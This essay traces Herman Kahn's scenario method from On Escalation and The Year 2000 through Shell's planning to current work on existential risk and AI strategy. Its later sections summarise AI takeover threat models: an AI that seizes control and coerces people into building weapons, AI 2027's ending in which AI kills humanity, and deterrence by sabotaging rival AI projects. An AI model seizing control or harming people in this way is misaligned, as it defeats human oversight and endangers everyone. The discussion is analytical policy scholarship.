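The critic Ronald Steel reviewed *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books in July 1965. He accepted that Kahn had built "a ladder, not an elevator" and that a government could in principle climb down, but he doubted that it could do so once bombs were falling. He worried more about the book's effect on its readers. For most people, Steel wrote, nuclear war's "unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability." They feared that the more ordinary such a war seemed, the more likely it would be, and Kahn was taking the mystery out of it by adding weapons in small doses.

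Steel was willing to think about nuclear war, but he was afraid that governments would start to see a limited one as a policy they could choose. His objection differs from Newman's earlier objection to counting the dead and from those Kahn had prepared for in 1962. An excerpt from *Thinking About the Unthinkable* on the Hudson Institute's website lists three: that nobody should think about these problems in detail, that only the military or the government should do so, and that the public should not see the results.

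Kahn replied, according to Steel, that states would escalate anyway and had better do so with some knowledge of the risks. Steel called this "not such a bad" answer and noted that Kahn shared some of the worry. Kahn conceded that if both sides came to believe in nuclear bargaining, they would be more likely to try it, and he warned that even slow, rung-by-rung escalation was a dangerous strategy.

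The reply is convincing for the lower rungs, since governments had been making threats and moving troops for centuries before Kahn numbered the steps. It is weaker for the rungs above the first nuclear explosion, because no two nuclear powers had ever climbed them and nobody could say that they would do so anyway. Kahn's account of the nuclear threshold also supports Steel. Kahn thought no other limit in war was so clear, partly because it was "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion", and he expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken it badly. If the threshold depends partly on emotion, a book that trains officials to feel less could weaken it too.

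Steel ended with Kahn's remark to a reporter that the United States had the power to do almost anything it wanted in Vietnam but held back because of public opinion. Strategists have kept writing about limited nuclear war, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Kahn's kind of analysis has therefore not been enough to cause a nuclear war, but that record cannot show whether it raised the risk of one.

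### Building *The Year 2000*

By the mid-1960s Kahn was using scenarios to think about much more than war. He and Anthony Wiener, a colleague at the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* in 1967 and explained their approach in an article for the journal *Daedalus*, *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967). They began with a "multifold trend" of thirteen long-term changes, many of them centuries old. These included the growth of scientific knowledge, rising wealth, the spread of cities, more literacy, a more secular culture and a greater capacity for mass destruction. They expected all thirteen to continue until at least the end of the century.

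Kahn and Wiener then looked back over the century in blocks of thirty-three years. A sensible person in 1900 could have foreseen that Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan would gain on Britain and France, but would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Depression and the rise of communism and fascism. They admitted that probably no research group in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed.

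Kahn and Wiener used a surprise-free projection, which extends current trends, adjusts them for whatever else the forecasters know or expect, and leaves out dramatic events. For example, extending the trend in world population without adjustment gave 7.2 billion people in 2000. Their adjusted figure was 6.4 billion, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

The name "surprise-free projection" is easily misunderstood. Kahn and Wiener thought their projection was less surprising than any other specific future, but they also wrote that thirty-three years without political and technological surprises would be very surprising. Because so many futures seemed about equally likely, a forecaster had to choose almost arbitrarily to have something specific to discuss. Sceptical readers could use the projection as something to disagree with.

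Kahn and Wiener used it to build a "Standard World" and eight "canonical variations". Two variations had more international cooperation and arms control. Three were about as peaceful and prosperous as those two, but their countries looked inward. The last three were more violent, though still without a large nuclear war. Within these groups, Kahn and Wiener varied factors such as the strength of communism, the morale of the democracies and the dynamism of Europe or Japan.

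The economic projections had mixed success. Kahn and Wiener thought that American output, about $692 billion in 1965, could reach from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion by 2000 in constant dollars, and their best estimate was near the top of that range. Output slightly more than tripled, to about $2,300 billion, inside the range but well below their best estimate. They were right that Japan would become one of the richest large countries.

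The forecast of the political map was less accurate. The Standard World of 2000 included East Germany and a Soviet Union of 350 million people, but both countries had ceased to exist by the end of 1991. The variations allowed for a weaker communist movement but still kept the Soviet Union among the ten major powers. Kahn and Wiener also listed surprises that their projection left out, including a dynamic China growing at 10 per cent a year. China grew at close to that rate from 1978 to 2000. Their method deserves some credit because they considered this possibility, but a reader who planned around the Standard World would have missed one of the largest economic changes of the period.

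### Grading the hundred innovations

The easiest part of *The Year 2000* to check is its list of one hundred technical innovations. In the *Daedalus* version, Kahn and Wiener thought most people would regard the first twenty-five as progress. They called the next twenty-five controversial because these included new means of surveillance and more destructive weapons. They added the last fifty for interest and to show how easily one could fill such a list. The list includes pocket telephones, home computers and cheap photocopying, along with programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

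Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to grade all hundred forecasts independently. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

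That pass mark is strict. A forecast failed if seven judges thought it had come true and gave it a 2 but the eighth gave it a 3. But a more forgiving method may not change the result much. The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright, went through the list and found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including health, defence, aerospace, materials, the environment, and computers and communication. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with about half or fewer in every other group. The four best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasting and the many uses of lasers. The four worst went to ground-based missile defence, nuclear explosions for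 digging and mining, and two forecasts of human hibernation.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had steady trends by 1967. Equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper year after year, and each fall in price brought in more users and more people able to invent something new. Human hibernation had no similar trend. Checking for such a trend is a useful test for forecasters, although Albright worked it out after seeing which forecasts had succeeded, and a long-running trend can still stop.

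Kahn and Wiener were more careful about whether computers would match the human mind. Item 76 on their list is the widespread use of computers for translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, design and, "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". In the book they thought computers would probably equal or surpass some of the most human-like intellectual abilities by 2000, but they put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of less likely developments. Some AI researchers expected far more. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites an account that John McCarthy founded Stanford's artificial intelligence project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but computers were still of limited use as general intellectual collaborators.

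### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener's score of 45 per cent looks fairly normal. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Wise's set of predictions differs too much from Kahn and Wiener's for a close comparison.

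Kahn and Wiener were too confident in their forecasts. They wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations they listed to arrive by then. If so, they were more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

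Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed only that each of those innovations had a "great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65 to 90 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, they should have expected about 60 successes. He rejects this reading because of a separate list of twenty-five less likely developments. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If all hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than anything on the second, each must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

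That last step relies heavily on a loose phrase, since Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole. But the *Daedalus* article supports Muehlhauser's conclusion, because there they introduced the hundred items as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur".

Muehlhauser is cautious about how much the test can prove, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items. That makes it hard to know which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. Many are also too vague to grade, and the judges disagreed most about those. "New techniques for keeping physically fit" was almost certain to come true. "Recoverable boosters for economic space launching" is harder to judge, because NASA had been recovering the space shuttle's boosters from the sea since 1981 but its launches were never cheap. Vague wording could also make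 a forecaster's confidence more reasonable, since almost any progress in an area might count as a success, but then Kahn and Wiener should have scored better than 45 per cent.

They also denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. This is a fair defence of the Standard World, which they presented as a baseline and expected events to upset. It is a much weaker defence of the hundred innovations, because they had said how likely they thought those were.

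## What have studies of global catastrophe and AI taken from Kahn?

Kahn's scenario method has lasted better than his forecasts. Oil companies, government agencies and AI researchers now write scenarios. Some learned the method from Kahn or cite him for it, while others do similar work with no sign that they got it from him. The best-documented case of borrowing is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell.

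### From the Hudson Institute to Shell

In 1965 Shell adopted a forecasting system called Unified Planning Machinery, which used recent trends to make estimates for the whole business, from oil wells to petrol pumps. The system assumed that Shell would keep growing. Planners came to doubt this, partly because the oil-exporting countries were organising through OPEC.

In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) used archives to trace how Shell took up scenarios. In 1967 two Shell economists, Ted Newland in London and Pierre Wack in France, went to seminars at the Hudson Institute. Wack tried the scenario method on the French oil market, and in 1971 he moved to London to lead a scenario team with Newland. Shell also paid to take part in a Hudson study of the political and social conditions that companies would face in the 1970s and 1980s.

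Kahn had mostly used scenarios to explore what could happen, whereas Wack wanted to use them to change what Shell's managers took for granted. He said that planning should "change the mental map of critical decision makers". His team therefore began by interviewing executives, sometimes asking what they would want a wizard to tell them about the future.

The team then separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. Wack used the Ganges as an example. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, anyone who knows the river can predict that floods will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after that. Wack thought that supply, demand and the business cycle could often be predicted in the same way, but that politics could not. Kahn and Wiener's thirteen long-term trends had served a similar purpose in *The Year 2000*, but Wack relied less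 on extending trends and more on tracing the consequences of particular events.

Fosbrook doubts that Shell changed the method as much as admirers of Wack believe. In 1974 Shell's team presented a low-growth scenario, "World of Internal Contradictions", and a high-growth one, "Business Expands". Fosbrook finds that both came almost word for word from Hudson. The business journalist Art Kleiner did much to create the popular picture of Wack as a mystic who taught Shell to see the future. Kleiner first wrote about him in 1989 and ghostwrote two of the best-known books by former Shell planners.

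Three former Shell planners have called the claim that Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis an urban legend, though the same popular account credits scenarios with that foresight. Galison notes that Shell's writers did warn that a glut of oil could turn into a shortage and give the Gulf states great power. But the company's 1973 scenarios included one in which the oil price rose slowly, one in which it crashed and one in which it rose fast and stayed high. A set that covers nearly every direction will include the right one whatever happens, so the match is weak evidence of foresight. A decision that Shell made because of the scenarios, and that its rivals did not make, would be better evidence. Fosbrook finds the link between the scenarios and Shell's profits questionable.

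The method spread from Shell and a few American think tanks into general planning, and *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) calls Kahn the generally acknowledged father of scenario analysis. Governments used it too. When the United States planned to bury nuclear weapons waste in New Mexico, it had to show how it would prevent accidental digging into the site for 10,000 years. Around 1990, a group of futurists wrote ten stories about how those protections could fail, set between 2091 and the thirteenth millennium. They wrote that "thinking the unthinkable is part of our task", and Galison traces both the phrase and the method to Kahn. In their first story, a feminist mining company understands the warning signs but does not believe them, because its members distrust the science of the men who put them there. Galison reads the stories as a guide to what worried the futurists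 at the time.

### Recovery and extinction

No similar record links Kahn to the study of global catastrophic risks, which threaten severe harm to humanity worldwide. Researchers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom built up this field from the early 2000s. Like Kahn, they asked about disasters that nobody had experienced, but it is unclear whether they took anything from him directly.

Bostrom and others also differ from Kahn over which disasters matter most. They give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Every row of Kahn's table of postwar states ends in recovery, so the table leaves out the outcome that matters most to them. His imaginary Doomsday Machine would have caused extinction, but he did not compare that with the outcomes in his table.

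The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks Kahn had the better approach. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he compares the argument from existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to outweigh any doubt that God exists. In both arguments, the size of the possible loss makes people attend to an event they would otherwise dismiss as very unlikely. Fuller believes that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone, but are strong enough to recover from their mistakes.

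Fuller would therefore develop the technologies survivors would need the day after a catastrophe. He expects this to be politically easier than preventing one, for example by disarming unilaterally. The technologies would also be useful if the catastrophe never came. His example is the internet, which he describes as designed to keep working after a nuclear attack. He prefers tools that are easy to repair after an unforeseen failure over tools built to withstand every failure designers can foresee.

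Fuller's history is shaky. He writes that "we did largely follow Kahn's advice", but the United States never built the civil defence that Kahn wanted. Paul Baran at RAND did design a distributed network to survive a nuclear attack, but the Defense Department built the ARPANET, from which the internet grew, mainly so that researchers could share computers. People who study existential risk dispute Fuller's claim that nobody could build a weapon that kills everyone, and he offers no evidence for it in the essay.

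The philosopher Derek Parfit had given a reason to treat extinction separately in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born afterwards. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for at least another billion years. Schell had made a similar distinction two years earlier between the deaths of the living and the loss of all later generations.

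Whether Parfit's argument defeats Fuller's depends partly on whether it is a loss when people never come to exist, which philosophers still dispute. Someone who counts only the living will judge the two wars much closer in severity. The answer also depends on how likely extinction is, because a very large loss matters less if it is almost certain not to happen. In practice, the two views often support the same precautions. Stored food and seeds would speed recovery from a war that killed a third of humanity, and might keep the last survivors alive after a worse one.

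Fuller's worry about tiny probabilities and enormous losses has become a common objection to research on extinction from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to the companies, infrastructure and politics that would have to be in place first. But they left out books, blogs and reports, where they note that much of the debate takes place, so their review may miss the best arguments as well as the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies briefly to this kind of scepticism, arguing that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

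### Deterring superintelligence

Some writers on AI cite Kahn's nuclear work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes how governments should handle AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, cites *On Thermonuclear War* for "thinking about the unthinkable". This acknowledges Kahn's attitude but does not show that the paper's theory of deterrence came from him.

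The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after mutual assured destruction. If one country were close to building superintelligence and could use it to dominate the others, a rival would have good reason to sabotage the project first, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. If the leading country expects this, it has less reason to race ahead.

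This threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war over Berlin, because a rival would have much less to lose from sabotage and might really do it. MAIM resembles Kahn's Type 3 deterrence in this way, since that also relies on limited responses. But MAIM relies on each country's AI projects staying vulnerable, whereas Kahn wanted the United States to reduce its own vulnerability so that its threats would be believed. His question about limited responses also applies to MAIM, because it is not obvious what would limit the reply if one nuclear power bombed another's data centres.

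Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) depends on countries being able to track their rivals' progress, which is harder than its supporters admit. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but a new algorithm developed in a guarded building may leave no sign outside it. A country could therefore fail to act in time, or attack a project that was no threat.

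Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that any superpower would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. Governments will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, they argue, and the right agreements and precautions could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that MAIM would create the danger. It doesn't remove Arnold's difficulty, because a frightened government with poor intelligence may strike early to be safe. Kahn worried that Soviet leaders might do the same.

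### Playing out an AI race

Researchers who study AI through games have borrowed more directly from Kahn's work on scenarios. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) cites Kahn and Wiener as pioneers of scenario analysis and traces Shell's method back to Kahn. It also repeats the story that scenarios helped Shell outperform its rivals after the 1973 oil shock. Two of the paper's four authors work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so it documents a link between Kahn and the study of existential risk, though through scenario planning and not his estimates of deaths in a nuclear war.

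Their game, *Intelligence Rising*, grew out of *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to explore the future of AI. Avin argued in it that experts from a single field tend to predict badly and that realistic role-play was among the most promising alternatives. Players act as the governments of the United States and China and as technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. The game began as free-form role-play in 2018 and gained formal rules the next year. Between September 2020 and July 2024 the team ran 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours. An outside specialist then questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

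Several patterns kept coming back:

- Players stole each other's AI models and research secrets in nearly every kind of game.
- Companies told governments that they cared about safety and often gave it low priority in private.
- Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and several often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time.
- The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.
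- Good outcomes almost always needed cooperation between competitors, which was hard to achieve and usually came from governments.

The game is good at showing how a plan can fail when other people respond to it, which an analyst writing both sides of a scenario may not notice. It is much weaker evidence about how likely each outcome is. The rules start the players in something like a race, so their racing is unsurprising. The findings also rest on the memories of three people whose beliefs changed because they ran the games. They reported that their concern about a direct military conflict over AI had "grown significantly" and that they had become more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their views may have changed because they learned something true about the world, or only because they saw the same fictional war so many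 times.

### An argument about extinction and a story with dates

In 2025 two groups used scenarios in almost opposite ways to study catastrophe from AI. Neither group necessarily took its method from Kahn, although one works at RAND.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer described how he and his colleagues at RAND started from the claim that AI could kill everyone and asked how it could do so. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet, and found that causing extinction by any of these means would be much harder than people assume. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The team concluded that extinction would be very difficult to cause but did not rule it out.

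This resembles Kahn's answer to the Nobel laureates who said that nations would "cease to exist". In both cases an analyst checks a sweeping claim about destruction with arithmetic. But the arithmetic can mislead if it only counts survivors. A world with 800,000 people might never recover, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* raises a different objection, that an AI that had already taken control of the world would not need to kill everyone with one weapon. It could force some people to attack others or build new weapons, and it could take as long as it liked. On this view the hard step is taking control, and a study of how many people a weapon can kill does not show whether an AI could do that.

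The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, started from the present instead. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The story then splits at a decision about whether to slow down, with one ending in which AI kills humanity and another in which people keep control. Kahn also liked scenarios that depended on a decision, but *AI 2027* went further than he usually did in attaching dates to events and publishing the forecasts behind them.

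They have since changed those forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch's *Parts of a 2025 forecast of dangerous AI* shows that three of the authors moved their estimates to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the story. If that pace held from the story's publication, events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

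This is a respectable result for such a detailed story, and readers can work it out only because the story gives dates. Many of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations were too vague to check in this way. But dates also make it easy for readers to mistake a scenario for a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports had made substantial errors about what it had believed and when.

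### Do vivid scenarios mislead?

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, explains why scenarios can distort people's sense of what is likely. People tend to judge everything else against the first case they hear, and a frightening story can make them ignore its probability. Added detail misleads them too, as it can in Kahn's Khrushchev dialogue. Governments can make this worse by asking for scenarios about one threat, which then seems more likely because officials have spent so long thinking about it.

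Their most telling example comes from RAND while Kahn worked there. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and to set up its decision-making for speed, and both made an accidental war more likely. The example shows that planning around a scenario can increase a danger the scenario leaves out. Kahn only partly shared this blind spot, since he also worried about accidental war.

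Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, made a more political version of the criticism in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, had reported for Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major catastrophe. The companies thought this would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and expected it within six to twelve months. They were also hurrying to educate members of Congress.

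Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied that American cybersecurity policy had followed this script for thirty years. Someone invents a disaster, journalists treat it as evidence of the threat, and the fear helps whoever is asking for a policy. He traces the "day after" exercise to RAND, which made it a formal method in the early 1990s and borrowed the name from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In one RAND exercise, published in 1996, Iran cripples its neighbours and the United States with cyberattacks. Lawson observes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of the country's response.

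Lawson gives good reason to ask who wrote a scenario and what they want from Congress, but he has not shown that the companies are wrong. A company can profit from a true warning, and Iran's record is little evidence of what attackers could do with much better AI. RAND wrote the 1996 exercise to help the Pentagon decide what security research to fund, not as a forecast. Lawson himself accepts that people should plan for emergencies they cannot predict.

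Montgomery and Nelson also see the case for scenarios. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies were warned that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they thought the plot very unlikely, so they did not act. An analyst who waits for a reliable probability can say nothing useful about an event that has never happened, which is why Kahn wrote scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, including dull ones, and changing as little of the present as possible. The last recommendation is risky for AI, because the present has been changing quickly. Even the people who ran *Intelligence Rising*, who had spent years simulating rapid progress, admitted that they were emotionally unprepared when it arrived.

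A scenario is easiest to defend when it reveals a weakness that matters whether or not the imagined events happen. In June 2001 American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a terrorist attack with smallpox. People didn't have to expect such an attack to see that hospitals had no room for a sudden rush of patients, or that state and federal officials would disagree about what to do.
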